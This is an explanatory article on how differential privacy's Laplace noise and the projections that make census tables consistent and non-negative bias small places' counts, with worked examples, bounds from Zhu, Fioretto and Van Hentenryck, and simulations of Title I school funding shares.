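# Ferdinando Fioretto on bias introduced by post-processing differentially private data

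## Why noisy counts are adjusted before release

Many statistical agencies protect the people in their data by adding random noise to the counts they publish. Before release, they usually adjust the noisy counts so that the parts of a table add up to its total and no place has a negative number of residents. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto, 2021) showed that this adjustment can bias the counts, although it doesn't weaken the privacy protection. *Post-processing of Differentially Private Data* (Zhu, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2022) then showed that it biases the counts for some places more than others.

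The two papers appeared at AAAI and IJCAI, both large artificial intelligence conferences, and use the census as their running example. Keyu Zhu, the first author of both papers, and Pascal Van Hentenryck worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Ferdinando Fioretto, a computer scientist, was then at Syracuse University and moved to the University of Virginia in August 2023.

### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

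Exact statistics can reveal private information about people even when each statistic looks harmless. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns $630,000. If the company had added a little random noise to both averages, nobody could tell whether the change came from the new salary or from the noise.

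Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turns this idea into a condition that one can prove. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one person's record is missing from one of them. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

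The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0, the two probabilities are equal and the output reveals nothing about anyone or anything in the data. Larger values allow more information to leak. At ε = 0.5, the setting in the 2021 paper's census experiments, e^ε is about 1.65. An observer who started with even odds on whether a particular person was in the data could be at most 62 percent sure after seeing the output.

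How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity of the published numbers, which is the most they can change in total when one person joins or leaves the data. For a headcount by county, the sensitivity is 1 because each person is counted once, in one county. In *Differential Privacy of Hierarchical Census Data*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Zhu (2020) wanted to publish the number of households of each size, which has a higher sensitivity. When someone leaves a household of three, the count of three-person households falls by one and the count of two-person households rises by one. That is a change of 2 at each geographic level, or 6 in total across national, state and county tables.

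The Laplace mechanism adds to each count an independent random draw from the Laplace distribution, with a scale λ equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. The density of a draw z is (1/2λ)e^(−|z|/λ), which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. A typical draw has size λ, and the variance is 2λ². (For experiments the group tends to use a whole-number version of the same distribution, the double-sided geometric.)

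Suppose a county has 2 residents over the age of 100, and the agency sets ε = 0.5. The sensitivity is 1, so λ = 2. If the noise drawn is +3, the noisy count is 5, and the density of that outcome is 0.056. If one of the two residents had not been in the data, the true count would have been 1 and the density of a 5 would have been 0.034. The ratio is 1.65, the maximum the definition allows. The same limit holds for every output, because changing the true count by one changes its distance from the output by at most one, and so changes the density by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), which equals e^ε.

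### What independent noise does to a table

A published table has to satisfy rules known in advance. In their 2020 paper, Fioretto and colleagues list three: the counts of a region's subregions add up to the region's count, every count is a non-negative whole number, and the counts at each geographic level add up to a total that is already public. Adding noise to the counts breaks these rules with high probability.

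Suppose a state has three counties with 2, 5 and 13 centenarians, and the state total of 20 is public. With λ = 2, noise of −3, +1 and +5 would not be unusual. The noisy counts would then be −1, 6 and 18, which add up to 23 instead of 20, and the first county's count would be negative.

The noisy county counts don't add up to the state total because the noise in each is drawn independently, so the errors need not cancel. Their variances add, so the gap tends to grow with the number of counties. For the 254 counties of Texas at this same λ, the sum would typically miss the state total by about 45. Publishing a noisy state total instead of the exact one would only add another independent error. Negative counts occur mainly where the true count is small. A county with 2 centenarians gets a noisy count below zero 18 percent of the time, while a county with 13 gets one less than once in a thousand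 draws.

*Postprocessing, Consistency, and the Challenges of Negative Numbers*, a Census Bureau newsletter on its 2020 system, says that noisy figures have "high statistical value", because the noise is unbiased and a skilled analyst can build its distribution into a model. This applies even to negative counts, such as a block with one 43-year-old woman that might come out with −1. But the bureau expects that most users would find the raw noisy tables confusing, because it has always published counts in whole numbers of people, and the numbers of men and women in a place have always added up to its population. The adjustment is therefore mostly for the readers' benefit, and neither privacy nor statistical validity requires it.

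### Why the adjustment costs no privacy

Post-processing is any change made to noisy counts without looking at the true data again. Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, meaning that if M is ε-differentially private, then applying M followed by any function g of its output is also ε-differentially private.

The proof is short. For any set O of adjusted tables, the adjusted table is in O exactly when the noisy table is in the set of noisy tables that g maps into O. That set is a set of outputs of M, so the inequality above already holds for it. Informally, a snooper with the noisy counts could make any adjustment the agency can, so if the noisy counts are safe to release, the adjusted ones are too.

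The theorem applies only if g works from the noisy output alone. If an agency replaced negative counts with zero only in counties where the true count was zero, every remaining negative count would reveal that somebody lives in that county. Fioretto and colleagues state the same condition in their 2025 chapter, that post-processing must not use the original data. The condition also covers the totals to which the counts must add up, which Zhu and colleagues assume in the 2021 paper are public and not sensitive. Using an exact total that was meant to be secret would leak information, and the theorem would not cover that leak.

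The post-processing theorem concerns only privacy. An agency could replace every noisy count with the number 7, and the result would be just as private as before. The agency can therefore adjust its tables however it likes without weakening privacy, but it needs a separate argument to show that the adjusted tables are accurate.

### Projection

The two papers study an adjustment called projection, which replaces the noisy table with the closest table that satisfies the rules. The closest table is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the counts. The census adjustment, part of the bureau's TopDown algorithm, relies on a step of this kind.

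The sum-only projection requires only that the counts add up to the public total. It divides the difference between the noisy sum and the public total equally among the n counts, lowering each count if the sum is too high and raising it if the sum is too low. In the example, the noisy sum is 3 too high, so each county's count falls by 1.

The non-negative projection also forbids counts below zero. No closed formula exists, but Zhu and colleagues give a method in the 2022 paper. They start from the sum-only result, subtract the same amount from every count, and set any negative counts to zero, choosing the amount so that the counts add up to the required total. In the example, the sum-only counts are −2, 5 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives −3, 4 and 16, and setting the −3 to zero leaves 0, 4 and 16, which add up to 20.

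| | County A | County B | County C | Sum | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| Noisy counts | −1 | 6 | 18 | 23 | 35 |
| Sum-only projection | −2 | 5 | 17 | 20 | 32 |
| Non-negative projection | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 14 |

The total error is guaranteed to fall at each step, whatever the draws. In their 2022 survey, *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues credit this result partly to a 2010 paper by Michael Hay and colleagues. The result requires the true table to satisfy the rules, which it does because the rules describe facts about it. It also requires the set of valid tables to be convex, meaning that every table on the straight line between two valid tables is also valid. Both versions meet this condition, because a mixture of two tables that add up to 20 also adds up to 20, and a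 mixture of non-negative counts is non-negative.

Call the noisy table N, the true table T, and the projection P, which is the valid table closest to N. In the triangle they form, the angle at P is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from P towards T would end closer to N, and by convexity it would end on a valid table, which contradicts the definition of P. The side opposite P, from N to T, is therefore the longest, so P is closer to the truth than N, unless N was already valid and the projection left it unchanged.

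This guarantee does not cover rounding, because whole numbers do not form a convex set (there is no whole number halfway between 2 and 3). If the true count is 3 and the estimate is 3.6, rounding to 4 increases the error. The projections in the 2021 and 2022 papers avoid this problem by allowing fractions. In the 2020 paper, Fioretto and colleagues required whole numbers. Their first formulation was intractable at census scale, and relaxing it and then rounding could again produce counts that did not add up, so they developed a specialised algorithm.

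The other limit, which is more important here, is that the guarantee covers the distance for the whole table and does not apply to any single county. In the example, the sum-only projection improved the table overall but moved County A from −1 to −2, further from its true count of 2. The non-negative projection then changed County B's count from exactly right to one too low.

### Bias and variance

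An error that repeatedly falls in the same direction would be worse for a county than a single unlucky draw of the noise. The bias of a published number is its average error over all possible draws of the noise, and its variance measures how widely it scatters around its own average. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so a method can do well on average squared error while doing badly on bias or variance.

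For a county with 2 centenarians, the raw noisy count at λ = 2 has no bias and a variance of 8, so its average squared error is 8. A rule that always publishes 3 has a bias of +1 and no variance, so its average squared error is only 1. But when someone sums or averages many such counts, the noisy counts give the better result, because their random errors largely cancel and the rule's bias does not. Across a hundred such counties, the noisy total typically misses the true 200 by about 28, while the rule gives 300.

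The sum-only projection uses the public total to remove some of the noise without introducing bias. Each county's error is its own noise minus the average noise across all counties, and since every noise draw has mean zero, so does the error. Zhu and colleagues calculate in the 2021 paper that the variance of each count falls from 2λ² to 2λ²(1 − 1/n). With three counties and λ = 2, the variance per county falls from 8 to 5.3, and the expected total squared error falls from 24 to 16.

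The non-negative projection reduces total error further. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Zhu and colleagues prove that projecting the noisy table directly gives the same answer as projecting the sum-only result. The triangle argument therefore applies again, so the non-negative version can never be further from the truth than the sum-only one. However, the ban on negative counts causes all of the bias. In *The unintended disparate effects of privacy in decision tasks*, a talk to federal statisticians, Fioretto (2024) said that post-processing reduces errors but increases unfairness.

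Adjusting a noisy table can bring it closer to the truth on every draw and still leave one county's count too high on average, because total distance adds up squared errors, and squaring removes their sign. Since the true and adjusted counts add up to the same public total, the biases across all the counties must sum to zero.

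## How forbidding negative counts creates bias

Now suppose the three counties have 1, 9 and 90 centenarians, and the total of 100 is public. The agency draws noise of −4, +2 and +5, which gives noisy counts of −3, 11 and 95. They add up to 103, so the sum-only projection lowers each count by 1, to −4, 10 and 94. The non-negative projection lowers each count by a further 2 and replaces the negative result with zero, which leaves 0, 8 and 92.

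Laplace noise is symmetric around zero, so the agency was equally likely to draw the same noise with opposite signs, +4, −2 and −5. The noisy counts would then be 5, 7 and 85, which fall 3 short of the total. Raising each by 1 gives 6, 8 and 86. None of these is negative, so both projections give the same table.

| | County A | County B | County C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| First draw, sum-only | −4 | 10 | 94 |
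| First draw, non-negative | 0 | 8 | 92 |
| Mirror draw, sum-only | 6 | 8 | 86 |
| Mirror draw, non-negative | 6 | 8 | 86 |
| Average, sum-only | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Average, non-negative | 3 | 8 | 89 |

Averaged over the two draws, the sum-only counts equal the true counts, but the non-negative counts are 2 too high for County A and 1 too low for each of the other two.

On the first draw, the non-negative projection is much more accurate than the sum-only projection, with a total squared error of 6 rather than 42. The same improvement creates the bias. Under the sum-only projection, County A's errors are −5 on one draw and +5 on the other, so they cancel. Forbidding negative counts shrinks the −5 error to −1 but leaves the +5 error unchanged, so they no longer cancel.

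### Why totals alone add no bias

The sum-only errors cancel in this way for every draw and its mirror image. They also cancel in tables with many totals, such as one in which counties add up to states and states to the nation. Zhu and colleagues prove this in the 2021 paper with an argument about reflections.

If x is the true table and y is the noisy one, then the reflection of y through x is 2x − y, the noisy table with every error reversed. The rules are linear equations that the true table satisfies. If a table v also satisfies them, so does its reflection 2x − v, because each of its totals is twice the required total minus the required total. Reflection also preserves distances, so if v is the valid table closest to y, then 2x − v is the valid table closest to 2x − y. The errors left after projecting a noisy table and its reflection are therefore opposites. Symmetric noise makes the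 two noisy tables equally likely, so the average error over all draws is zero.

The reflection argument also shows how the non-negative projection introduces bias. The table 6, 8, 86 is valid, but its reflection, −4, 10, 94, is not, because it contains a negative count.

Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck point out in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) that rounding to whole numbers need not add bias either. If the agency rounds at random, so that 3.6 becomes 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, the rounded count still averages 3.6.

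### The common deduction

The further 2 that the non-negative projection took from each county in the example is the common deduction, which Zhu and colleagues write as T in the 2022 paper. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the sum-only counts and C the public total. The published count for county i is

max(sᵢ − T, 0),

where T is the non-negative number that solves

max(s₁ − T, 0) + … + max(sₙ − T, 0) = C.

T now stands for the deduction, not the true table. At T = 0, the left side is at least C, because leaving negative counts out of a sum can only raise it. As T grows, the left side falls continuously to zero, so exactly one value of T makes it equal C. In the example, the left side starts at 10 + 94 = 104, and deducting 2 from each of the two positive counts brings it to 100.

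The projection minimises the sum of squared changes, so it deducts the same amount from every county that stays above zero. If it took 3 from one of these counties and 1 from another, their squared changes would add up to 10. Taking 2 from each would preserve the total and reduce that sum to 8, so the unequal deductions could not have produced the closest table.

Compared with the sum-only result, a negative count rises to zero and a positive count falls by T (or to zero, if it was smaller than T). Since the sum-only projection has no bias, a county's bias is its average rise minus its average fall. County C has 90 centenarians, so only a very large error would make its count negative. In practice its count only falls, while County A's often rises.

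How much a large county loses depends on the rest of the table. In the three-county example, a single count of −4 lowers each of the others by 2. If one county in Texas came out at −4 and the other 253 were well above zero, each of those would lose only 0.016. But if a state has many nearly empty counties and one large one, almost all of the correction falls on the large one. Zhu and colleagues prove that T can reach, but never exceed, the combined size of all the negative counts.

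### The bias of a single count

T has no closed formula, so the exact bias in a whole table is hard to write down. The bias is much easier to express for a single count x with no required total, where the only adjustment is to replace a negative noisy count with zero.

This adjustment changes nothing when the noisy count is positive. When it is negative, the adjustment adds exactly the shortfall below zero. The bias is therefore the probability of a negative noisy count times the average shortfall when one occurs. With Laplace noise, the probability of a draw below −x is ½e^(−x/λ). The tail of the Laplace distribution is exponential, which means that a draw known to be below −x is below it by λ on average, whatever x is. Multiplying the two gives

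bias = (λ/2) × e^(−x/λ).

Fioretto and his co-authors obtain the same result by integrating over the noise, and extend it to any minimum ℓ below the true count by replacing x with x − ℓ. Ko, Ziani and Fioretto (2025), in *Optimal Allocation of Privacy Budget on Hierarchical Data Release*, add a formula for the variance. For λ = 10, which for a headcount corresponds to a privacy loss of 0.1, the two formulas give these values:

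| True count | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 75 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 123 | 126 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 196 | 196 |
| Any, with negatives allowed | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The bias is largest, λ/2, for an empty county and nearly disappears once the count reaches five times λ. The adjustment also reduces average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, most for an empty county, where the error is halved. An agency that judged its methods only by squared error would see an improvement for counties of every size and would not notice the bias.

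McGlinchey and Mason (2021) prove in *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* that no adjustment can keep every published count nonnegative without introducing bias. If a county's true count is zero, an unbiased published count must average zero, and a count that is never negative can do so only if it is always zero. But Laplace noise can turn any true count into any noisy count, so a rule that publishes zero for every noisy count this county might produce will publish zero for all counties, including those with positive true counts. The same argument applies to a single county in a table with a public total.

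McGlinchey and Mason consider subtracting a fixed amount from the noisy count before cutting at zero, which lowers the worst-case bias a little. At λ = 10, the best amount to subtract is about 3.5, which reduces the worst-case bias from 5 to 3.5. But large counts, which had almost no bias before, are then 3.5 too low on average. No rule can do much better, because the inequality in their proof implies a worst-case bias of at least 2.8 at this λ. They also examine redrawing the noise until the count is non-negative, which is worse. Redrawing weakens the privacy guarantee, so the agency has to double λ to compensate, and the bias for an empty county becomes 20 instead of 5.

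Setting negative counts to zero can only add people, so it raises the sum of a table. With true counts of 1, 9 and 90 and λ = 10, it adds 6.6 people on average. The deduction T removes them. Ko and colleagues saw a sign of this in simulations for Wyoming, using a state count, 128 census tracts and 20,975 blocks. They first set negative noisy counts to zero and then projected the counts so that the levels agreed. The projection slightly reduced the squared bias across the table.

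This result might seem to conflict with the 2022 survey, in which Fioretto and colleagues describe the same kind of projection as making differences in bias worse. Both can be true. The deduction offsets some of the upward bias in small counts, which brings down the squared bias when most counts are small. But it takes the full T from large counts and less from counts that are already at or near zero, so the gap between them widens. (The 2022 paper measures this gap with a quantity called alpha-fairness.)

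A smaller λ would help more than any of these adjustments, but it would weaken privacy. Ko and colleagues kept the total privacy loss fixed and allocated more of it to blocks, where counts are small and numerous, instead of dividing it equally among the three levels. In the Wyoming simulations, the equal division produced about ten times the squared bias and four times the variance of their allocation.

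### A bound for the whole table

For a table with totals, the 2021 paper gives an upper limit on the bias in place of an exact value. Let n be the number of counties, r the smallest true count among them, and C′ the largest error that any county could have in any valid table. In the example, C′ is 99, because a valid table could put all 100 centenarians in County A. The bias of every county, in either direction, is then at most

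C′ × e^(−r/λ) × [1 + r/λ + (r/λ)²/2! + … + (r/λ)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

The proof starts with the draws in which the absolute values of the noise in all the counties add up to at most r. The sum-only projection never moves the table further from the truth, so no county's error can exceed r and no count can fall below zero. The two projections therefore give the same result. These draws also come in mirror-image pairs, so their errors cancel by the reflection argument.

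All of the bias therefore comes from the remaining draws, in which the noise adds up to more than r. No county's error can exceed C′ in those draws, so the bound is C′ times the probability of such a draw. Everything after C′ in the formula is that probability.

Zhu and colleagues tested the bound on New Mexico, which has 33 counties. The smallest count was 348 and λ was 5. The bound was 0.29, and the largest bias they measured was 0.06.

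The measured 0.06 is almost certainly sampling error from a limited number of simulation runs, so its closeness to the bound is misleading. The true bias is far smaller. The absolute values of the noise in 33 counties add up to 165 on average, and they exceed 348 in only about four draws out of ten million. Even then, a count would become negative only if most of that noise fell on one small county. For a single count of 348 at λ = 5, the formula above gives a bias of about 10⁻³⁰.

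The bound holds but is very loose, and it is least informative where bias is a real concern. If the smallest count is zero, the exponential and the sum in brackets both equal 1, which leaves C′. The theorem then guarantees only that the average error is no larger than the largest possible error. A single empty county is enough to cause this, however large the other counts are. The bound is hardly better when the smallest count is 1. For the example at λ = 10, it is 99 people, while the bias of a single count of 1 cut at zero is 4.5.

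The theorem establishes that the bias disappears when every count is large compared with the noise. Zhu and colleagues illustrated this by adding the same number to every county's true count and repeating their simulation. The bias shrank as the added number grew and eventually vanished. They suggest that agencies could use such results to decide how finely to divide their data, since merging small areas or categories into larger ones raises the smallest count.

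### Variance and the number of counties

The 2021 paper also found that counties of the same size can get different amounts of random error, even when negative counts are allowed. The variance given earlier for the sum-only case, 2λ²(1 − 1/n), depends only on the noise and on n, the number of counties that share the public total.

This happens because a public total removes a fixed amount of noise. The variance summed over all n counties falls from 2λ²n to 2λ²(n − 1), a reduction equal to the variance of one noisy count. The counties share this reduction equally, so each gets more of it when there are fewer counties. In a state with one county, the total would equal the county's count, leaving no error. In a state with very many counties, the error in each count is almost the same as the original Laplace noise.

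Zhu and colleagues checked the formula on Arizona and Texas with λ = 10 and 80,000 simulation runs. Without the projection, the variance would be 200.

| | Counties | Variance, theory | Variance, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 15 | 186.67 | 186.88 |
| Texas | 254 | 199.21 | 199.32 |

The measurements agree with the theory to within sampling error. A county in Arizona therefore gets a slightly more reliable count than an identical county in Texas, only because Arizona has fewer counties. Zhu and colleagues warn that this could lead to unequal treatment when officials use the counts to make decisions.

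The difference is small. Arizona's variance is about 6 percent lower, which makes its typical error 13.7 people instead of 14.1. The gap matters more for states with very few counties. Each of Hawaii's five counties would have a variance of 160, and each county in a two-county state would have a variance of 100. Following the paper's advice to avoid unfairness by releasing quantities of similar size would not close this gap, which depends only on n. It would do more about the effects of replacing negative counts with zero, which at the same λ gives an empty county a variance of 75 and a large one a variance of nearly 200.

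## Unequal error across places and a remedy for funding formulas

In the 2022 paper, Zhu and colleagues measure unequal error with α-fairness. An adjustment is α-fair if the largest bias of any place minus the smallest is at most α, so at α = 0 every place has the same bias. In the example with 1, 9 and 90 centenarians, the biases averaged over the two draws were +2, −1 and −1, so α is 2 − (−1) = 3 people.

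The measure ignores a place's size. County A's average published count was three times its true count, and County C's was about 1 percent too low, but α is only the difference of 3 people. The measure also ignores variance, so two places with the same bias count as equally treated even if one has much more random error.

### How large the gap can be

In the paper's main theorem, Zhu and colleagues prove that the non-negative projection always gives the smallest place the highest bias and the largest place the lowest, so α is the difference between those two biases.

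The ordering has two causes. A smaller place has negative counts more often, so it gains more when they are set to zero. A larger place also tends to lose more to the common deduction T. Zhu and colleagues prove this by swapping the counts of two places in any sum-only table. The swap leaves T unchanged, because T depends only on the list of counts. The version that gives the larger place the larger count is at least as likely as the other, since reversing the true order takes more noise. The larger count always loses at least as much to T as the smaller one, so on average the larger place does too.

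T has no closed formula, so the theorem gives bounds on α. The lower bound leaves out T, sets negative sum-only counts to zero without deducting anything, and compares the biases of the smallest and largest places. The upper bound adds the average total of the negative counts, which T cannot exceed.

In the two-draw example, County A's sum-only counts of −4 and 6 become 0 and 6, which gives a bias of +2. County C's counts still average 90, so the lower bound on α is 2. The negative counts total 4 in absolute value on one draw and 0 on the other, an average of 2, so the upper bound is 4. The actual α is 3, halfway between the bounds.

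α also cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest true counts, because a smaller place's average published count is never higher than a larger one's. As the noise grows very large, every place's average published count approaches the same number, and α approaches that difference.

If all the true counts are equal, every place has the same bias by symmetry, and since the biases must sum to zero, each one is zero. If any two true counts differ, α is positive for any amount of Laplace or Gaussian noise. α can still be negligible, as in New Mexico, where even the smallest county's count was far larger than the noise.

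Zhu and colleagues tested the bounds on household counts for Hawaii, which has 453,558 households in five counties. They ran the simulation 1,000,000 times with Laplace noise and again with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and gives a slightly weaker form of differential privacy.

| Noise | α | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, λ = 10 | 0.0245 | 0.0242 | 0.0288 |
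| Gaussian, σ = 25 | 0.0910 | 0.0897 | 0.1085 |

These biases are fractions of a household, too small to matter much even in Kalawao, a Hawaiian county with fewer than a hundred residents. The random error, which α does not measure, does matter there, because with the Laplace noise it is typically about 13 households in each county.

The printed bounds cannot both be right. The upper bound exceeds the lower one by the average total of the negative counts. The smallest county's part of that total is at least as large as the lower bound, so the upper bound should be at least twice the lower one, but in the table it is only about 1.2 times as large. Sampling error may partly explain the Laplace row, whose bounds are simulation averages. Even after a million runs, the difference between two counties' average errors would be uncertain by about 0.02 households, nearly as much as the reported α.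 The theorem's proof does not depend on these figures, but they are weak evidence that the bounds are tight.

### From counts to school funding

Unequal bias matters more when a formula turns counts into money. One example is Title I, a part of the 1965 Elementary and Secondary Education Act under which US school districts receive basic grants worth about $6.5 billion. In the version of the formula that Zhu and colleagues study, district i receives the share

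aᵢxᵢ / (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ),

where xᵢ is the number of children aged 5 to 17 in poor families and aᵢ is a weight that reflects spending per student.

Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, appear to have been the first to simulate this formula with differentially private counts. They used the number of children eligible for free school lunches in 15,650 districts as a stand-in for the real counts, added Laplace noise, and set negative results to zero. In Michigan, small districts gained funding and large ones lost it. The largest districts lost about 0.001 percent of their funding at ε = 10 and about half of it at ε = 0.001.

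Setting negative counts to zero inflates the counts of children in small districts. This raises the total that the formula divides by, so every large district's share shrinks. Pujol and colleagues compare the loss to a tax on large districts that pays for equal privacy everywhere. The effect was weaker in Florida than in Michigan. Florida had 74 districts in the data, compared with Michigan's 888, and fewer very small ones.

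The formula is itself a second source of bias. In their 2021 paper on fair decisions, Fioretto and colleagues show that unbiased counts can still produce biased shares, because the formula divides one noisy number by another. The bias is roughly half the variance of the noise times the curvature of the formula. If all the weights are equal, the noise variance is v and the true counts add up to S, their approximation gives district i a bias of

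v(nxᵢ − S) / S³.

This is positive for districts larger than average and negative for smaller ones, so it counteracts the effect of setting negative counts to zero. The second effect was stronger in their simulation for New York, where small districts typically received too much and some large ones received up to $42,000 too little. A linear formula, such as a fixed payment per child, would add no bias of its own.

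Zhu and colleagues extended the simulation in 2022 to more than 16,000 districts, using data based on the 2010 census and 200,000 draws of the noise. They found that the largest district in Los Angeles could receive up to $99,000 less than it was entitled to. They don't state the privacy loss behind this figure, but their later results suggest it was ε = 0.01. The gap between the most and least favoured districts was about $2,000 at ε = 0.1, about $110,000 at ε = 0.01, and more than $5 million at ε = 0.001.

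### Adjusting the shares instead of the counts

The $99,000 loss arises under what Zhu and colleagues call the baseline mechanism, which sets negative noisy counts to zero and then applies the funding formula. They propose reversing the order with the projection onto simplex mechanism. It applies the formula to the noisy counts, including negative ones, and then replaces the resulting shares with the closest list of shares that are non-negative and add up to 1. The simplex is the set of all such lists.

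Suppose the three counties are school districts with 1, 9 and 90 eligible children and equal weights, and the noisy counts are again −3, 11 and 95. The baseline replaces the negative count with 0 and divides each count by the new sum of 106. This gives shares of 0, 10.4 and 89.6 percent.

The proposed mechanism first divides −3, 11 and 95 by their sum of 103, which gives −2.9, 10.7 and 92.2 percent. To remove the negative share, it raises A's share to zero and subtracts half of those 2.9 points from each of the other two shares. The final shares are 0, 9.2 and 90.8 percent.

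On the mirror draw, the noisy counts are 5, 7 and 85. None is negative, so both mechanisms give 5.2, 7.2 and 87.6 percent. Averaged over the two draws, the results are:

| | District A | District B | District C | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | |
| Baseline, average share | 2.6% | 8.8% | 88.6% | |
| Baseline, bias in points | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| Projection onto simplex, average share | 2.6% | 8.2% | 89.2% | |
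| Projection onto simplex, bias in points | +1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.4 |

The baseline shrinks B and C in the same proportion, so most of the loss falls on C. The new mechanism takes the same number of points from each. This helps C and leaves A's gain unchanged, but B now loses almost 9 percent of its true share, compared with about 2 percent under the baseline, while C loses less than 1 percent. An official who cared about proportional losses might prefer the baseline, even though its α is higher.

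With thousands of districts, an equal division of the loss takes very little from each one, and the largest districts benefit most. Zhu and colleagues also compare the two mechanisms by the cost of privacy, the extra budget needed to make up the expected shortfall of every district that loses money. The values in the 2022 conference paper are fractions of the total budget, shown here with the equivalent for $6.5 billion:

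| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, baseline | 3.00 × 10⁻⁷ ($1,950) | 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ ($110,500) | 8.06 × 10⁻⁴ ($5.2 million) |
| α, projection onto simplex | 1.50 × 10⁻⁷ ($975) | 1.75 × 10⁻⁶ ($11,400) | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ ($145,000) |
| Cost of privacy, baseline | 1.62 × 10⁻⁵ ($105,000) | 1.33 × 10⁻³ ($8.6 million) | 5.90 × 10⁻² ($384 million) |
| Cost of privacy, projection onto simplex | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ ($92,000) | 1.04 × 10⁻³ ($6.8 million) | 3.49 × 10⁻² ($227 million) |

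The new mechanism reduces α by a factor of 2 at ε = 0.1, about 10 at ε = 0.01 and 36 at ε = 0.001. The cost of privacy falls much less, by 13, 22 and 41 percent respectively. Zhu and colleagues claim in their introduction that both measures fall by up to an order of magnitude, but their table supports this only for α.

Noisy counts can also lead to unequal treatment of places under rules other than funding formulas. Pujol and colleagues also simulated the rule that decides which jurisdictions must provide election materials in a minority language. At ε = 0.1, the rule classified Maricopa County in Arizona correctly every time, but Knox County in Texas only 63 percent of the time, because Knox is much closer to the legal threshold. Their remedy uses the noisy counts to estimate the probability that a jurisdiction qualifies, and grants coverage if that probability exceeds a chosen level. At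 ε = 1, it could raise the lowest success rate among qualifying jurisdictions from 54 to 80 percent, but the expected number of jurisdictions covered by mistake would rise from 334 to 870.

Both remedies need the unadjusted noisy counts, which the Census Bureau has released for parts of the 2020 census. Neither remedy removes the bias from the published counts. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2023), proposes an algorithm to reduce the bias that the projection causes.

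### Is the new mechanism close to optimal?

Zhu and colleagues call their mechanism near-optimal. The optimal mechanism would have the smallest α, which is found by comparing a mechanism's average shares with the true ones. For any particular set of districts, that mechanism would ignore the noisy counts and always pay the true shares, giving an α of zero. An agency can't do that without using the confidential data.

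They therefore minimise a substitute that compares the final shares with the noisy shares instead of the true ones. It also measures the gap on each draw and then averages, whereas α measures the gap between averages. They prove that the projection onto simplex mechanism is the unique best solution to this problem.

In the example's first draw, any valid list of shares must raise District A by at least 2.9 points, so the other two districts must together lose at least that much. The gap between the largest rise and the largest fall is smallest when those two lose equal amounts. The gap is 4.4 points under the new mechanism and 5.5 under the baseline.

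By the triangle inequality, this result limits the true α to at most the average value of the substitute plus the gap created by the formula's own bias. But it doesn't show that the mechanism is close to the best possible, because another mechanism could move further from the noisy shares on individual draws and still end up closer to the true shares on average. The evidence that α is much lower than the baseline's comes from the simulation, and it is strong at the two smaller values of ε.

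The proof gives no reason to prefer the new mechanism on the cost of privacy. Zhu and colleagues use a similar substitute problem for this cost, and both mechanisms solve it whenever the weighted noisy counts have a positive sum, as they almost always would for a whole country. In the example, both mechanisms take a total of 2.9 points from B and C on the first draw and differ only in how they divide the loss. The average total loss is therefore the same, about $1,600 on a budget of $100,000.

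The savings in the national simulation probably come from the many small districts. When some of them have negative shares, the new mechanism subtracts an equal amount from every positive share, including those of other small districts, which offsets part of their upward bias. The baseline reduces all shares in proportion to their size, so it subtracts almost nothing from small districts.

### Errors already in the data

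These simulations treat the original counts as the truth. *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (Steed, Liu and colleagues, 2022) questions that assumption and examines how both ordinary data error and differential privacy affect Title I grants. Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022) reported the study's finding that errors led to misallocated funds. If the original counts already send money to the wrong districts, a shortfall measured against them may be a poor guide to what a district deserves.

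The objection is strongest when the privacy noise is modest. At ε = 0.01, the baseline's cost of privacy is 0.13 percent of the budget. The baseline reduces all large districts' shares in roughly the same proportion, so the $99,000 loss in Los Angeles is probably on the order of 0.1 percent of the district's grant. An error of that size in the poverty count would matter just as much. At ε = 0.001, the cost reaches 5.9 percent of the budget, and the privacy noise is much harder to dismiss.

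The comparison between the two kinds of error depends on how one models the data error, and statisticians have disputed the method that Steed and colleagues used. In *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, Cui, Gong and colleagues argue that the method's probability model is inconsistent and that its estimator is inadmissible, meaning that another estimator is never worse on average and is sometimes better. Steed and colleagues published a response in 2023.

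Privacy noise still causes bias when the data contain other errors. This bias penalises large districts on average across draws of the noise, so it would accumulate over repeated releases. Data error can also create bias, because the approximation for the formula's own bias depends only on the variance of the error. Sampling error in a poverty survey, for example, would have the same kind of effect as privacy noise.

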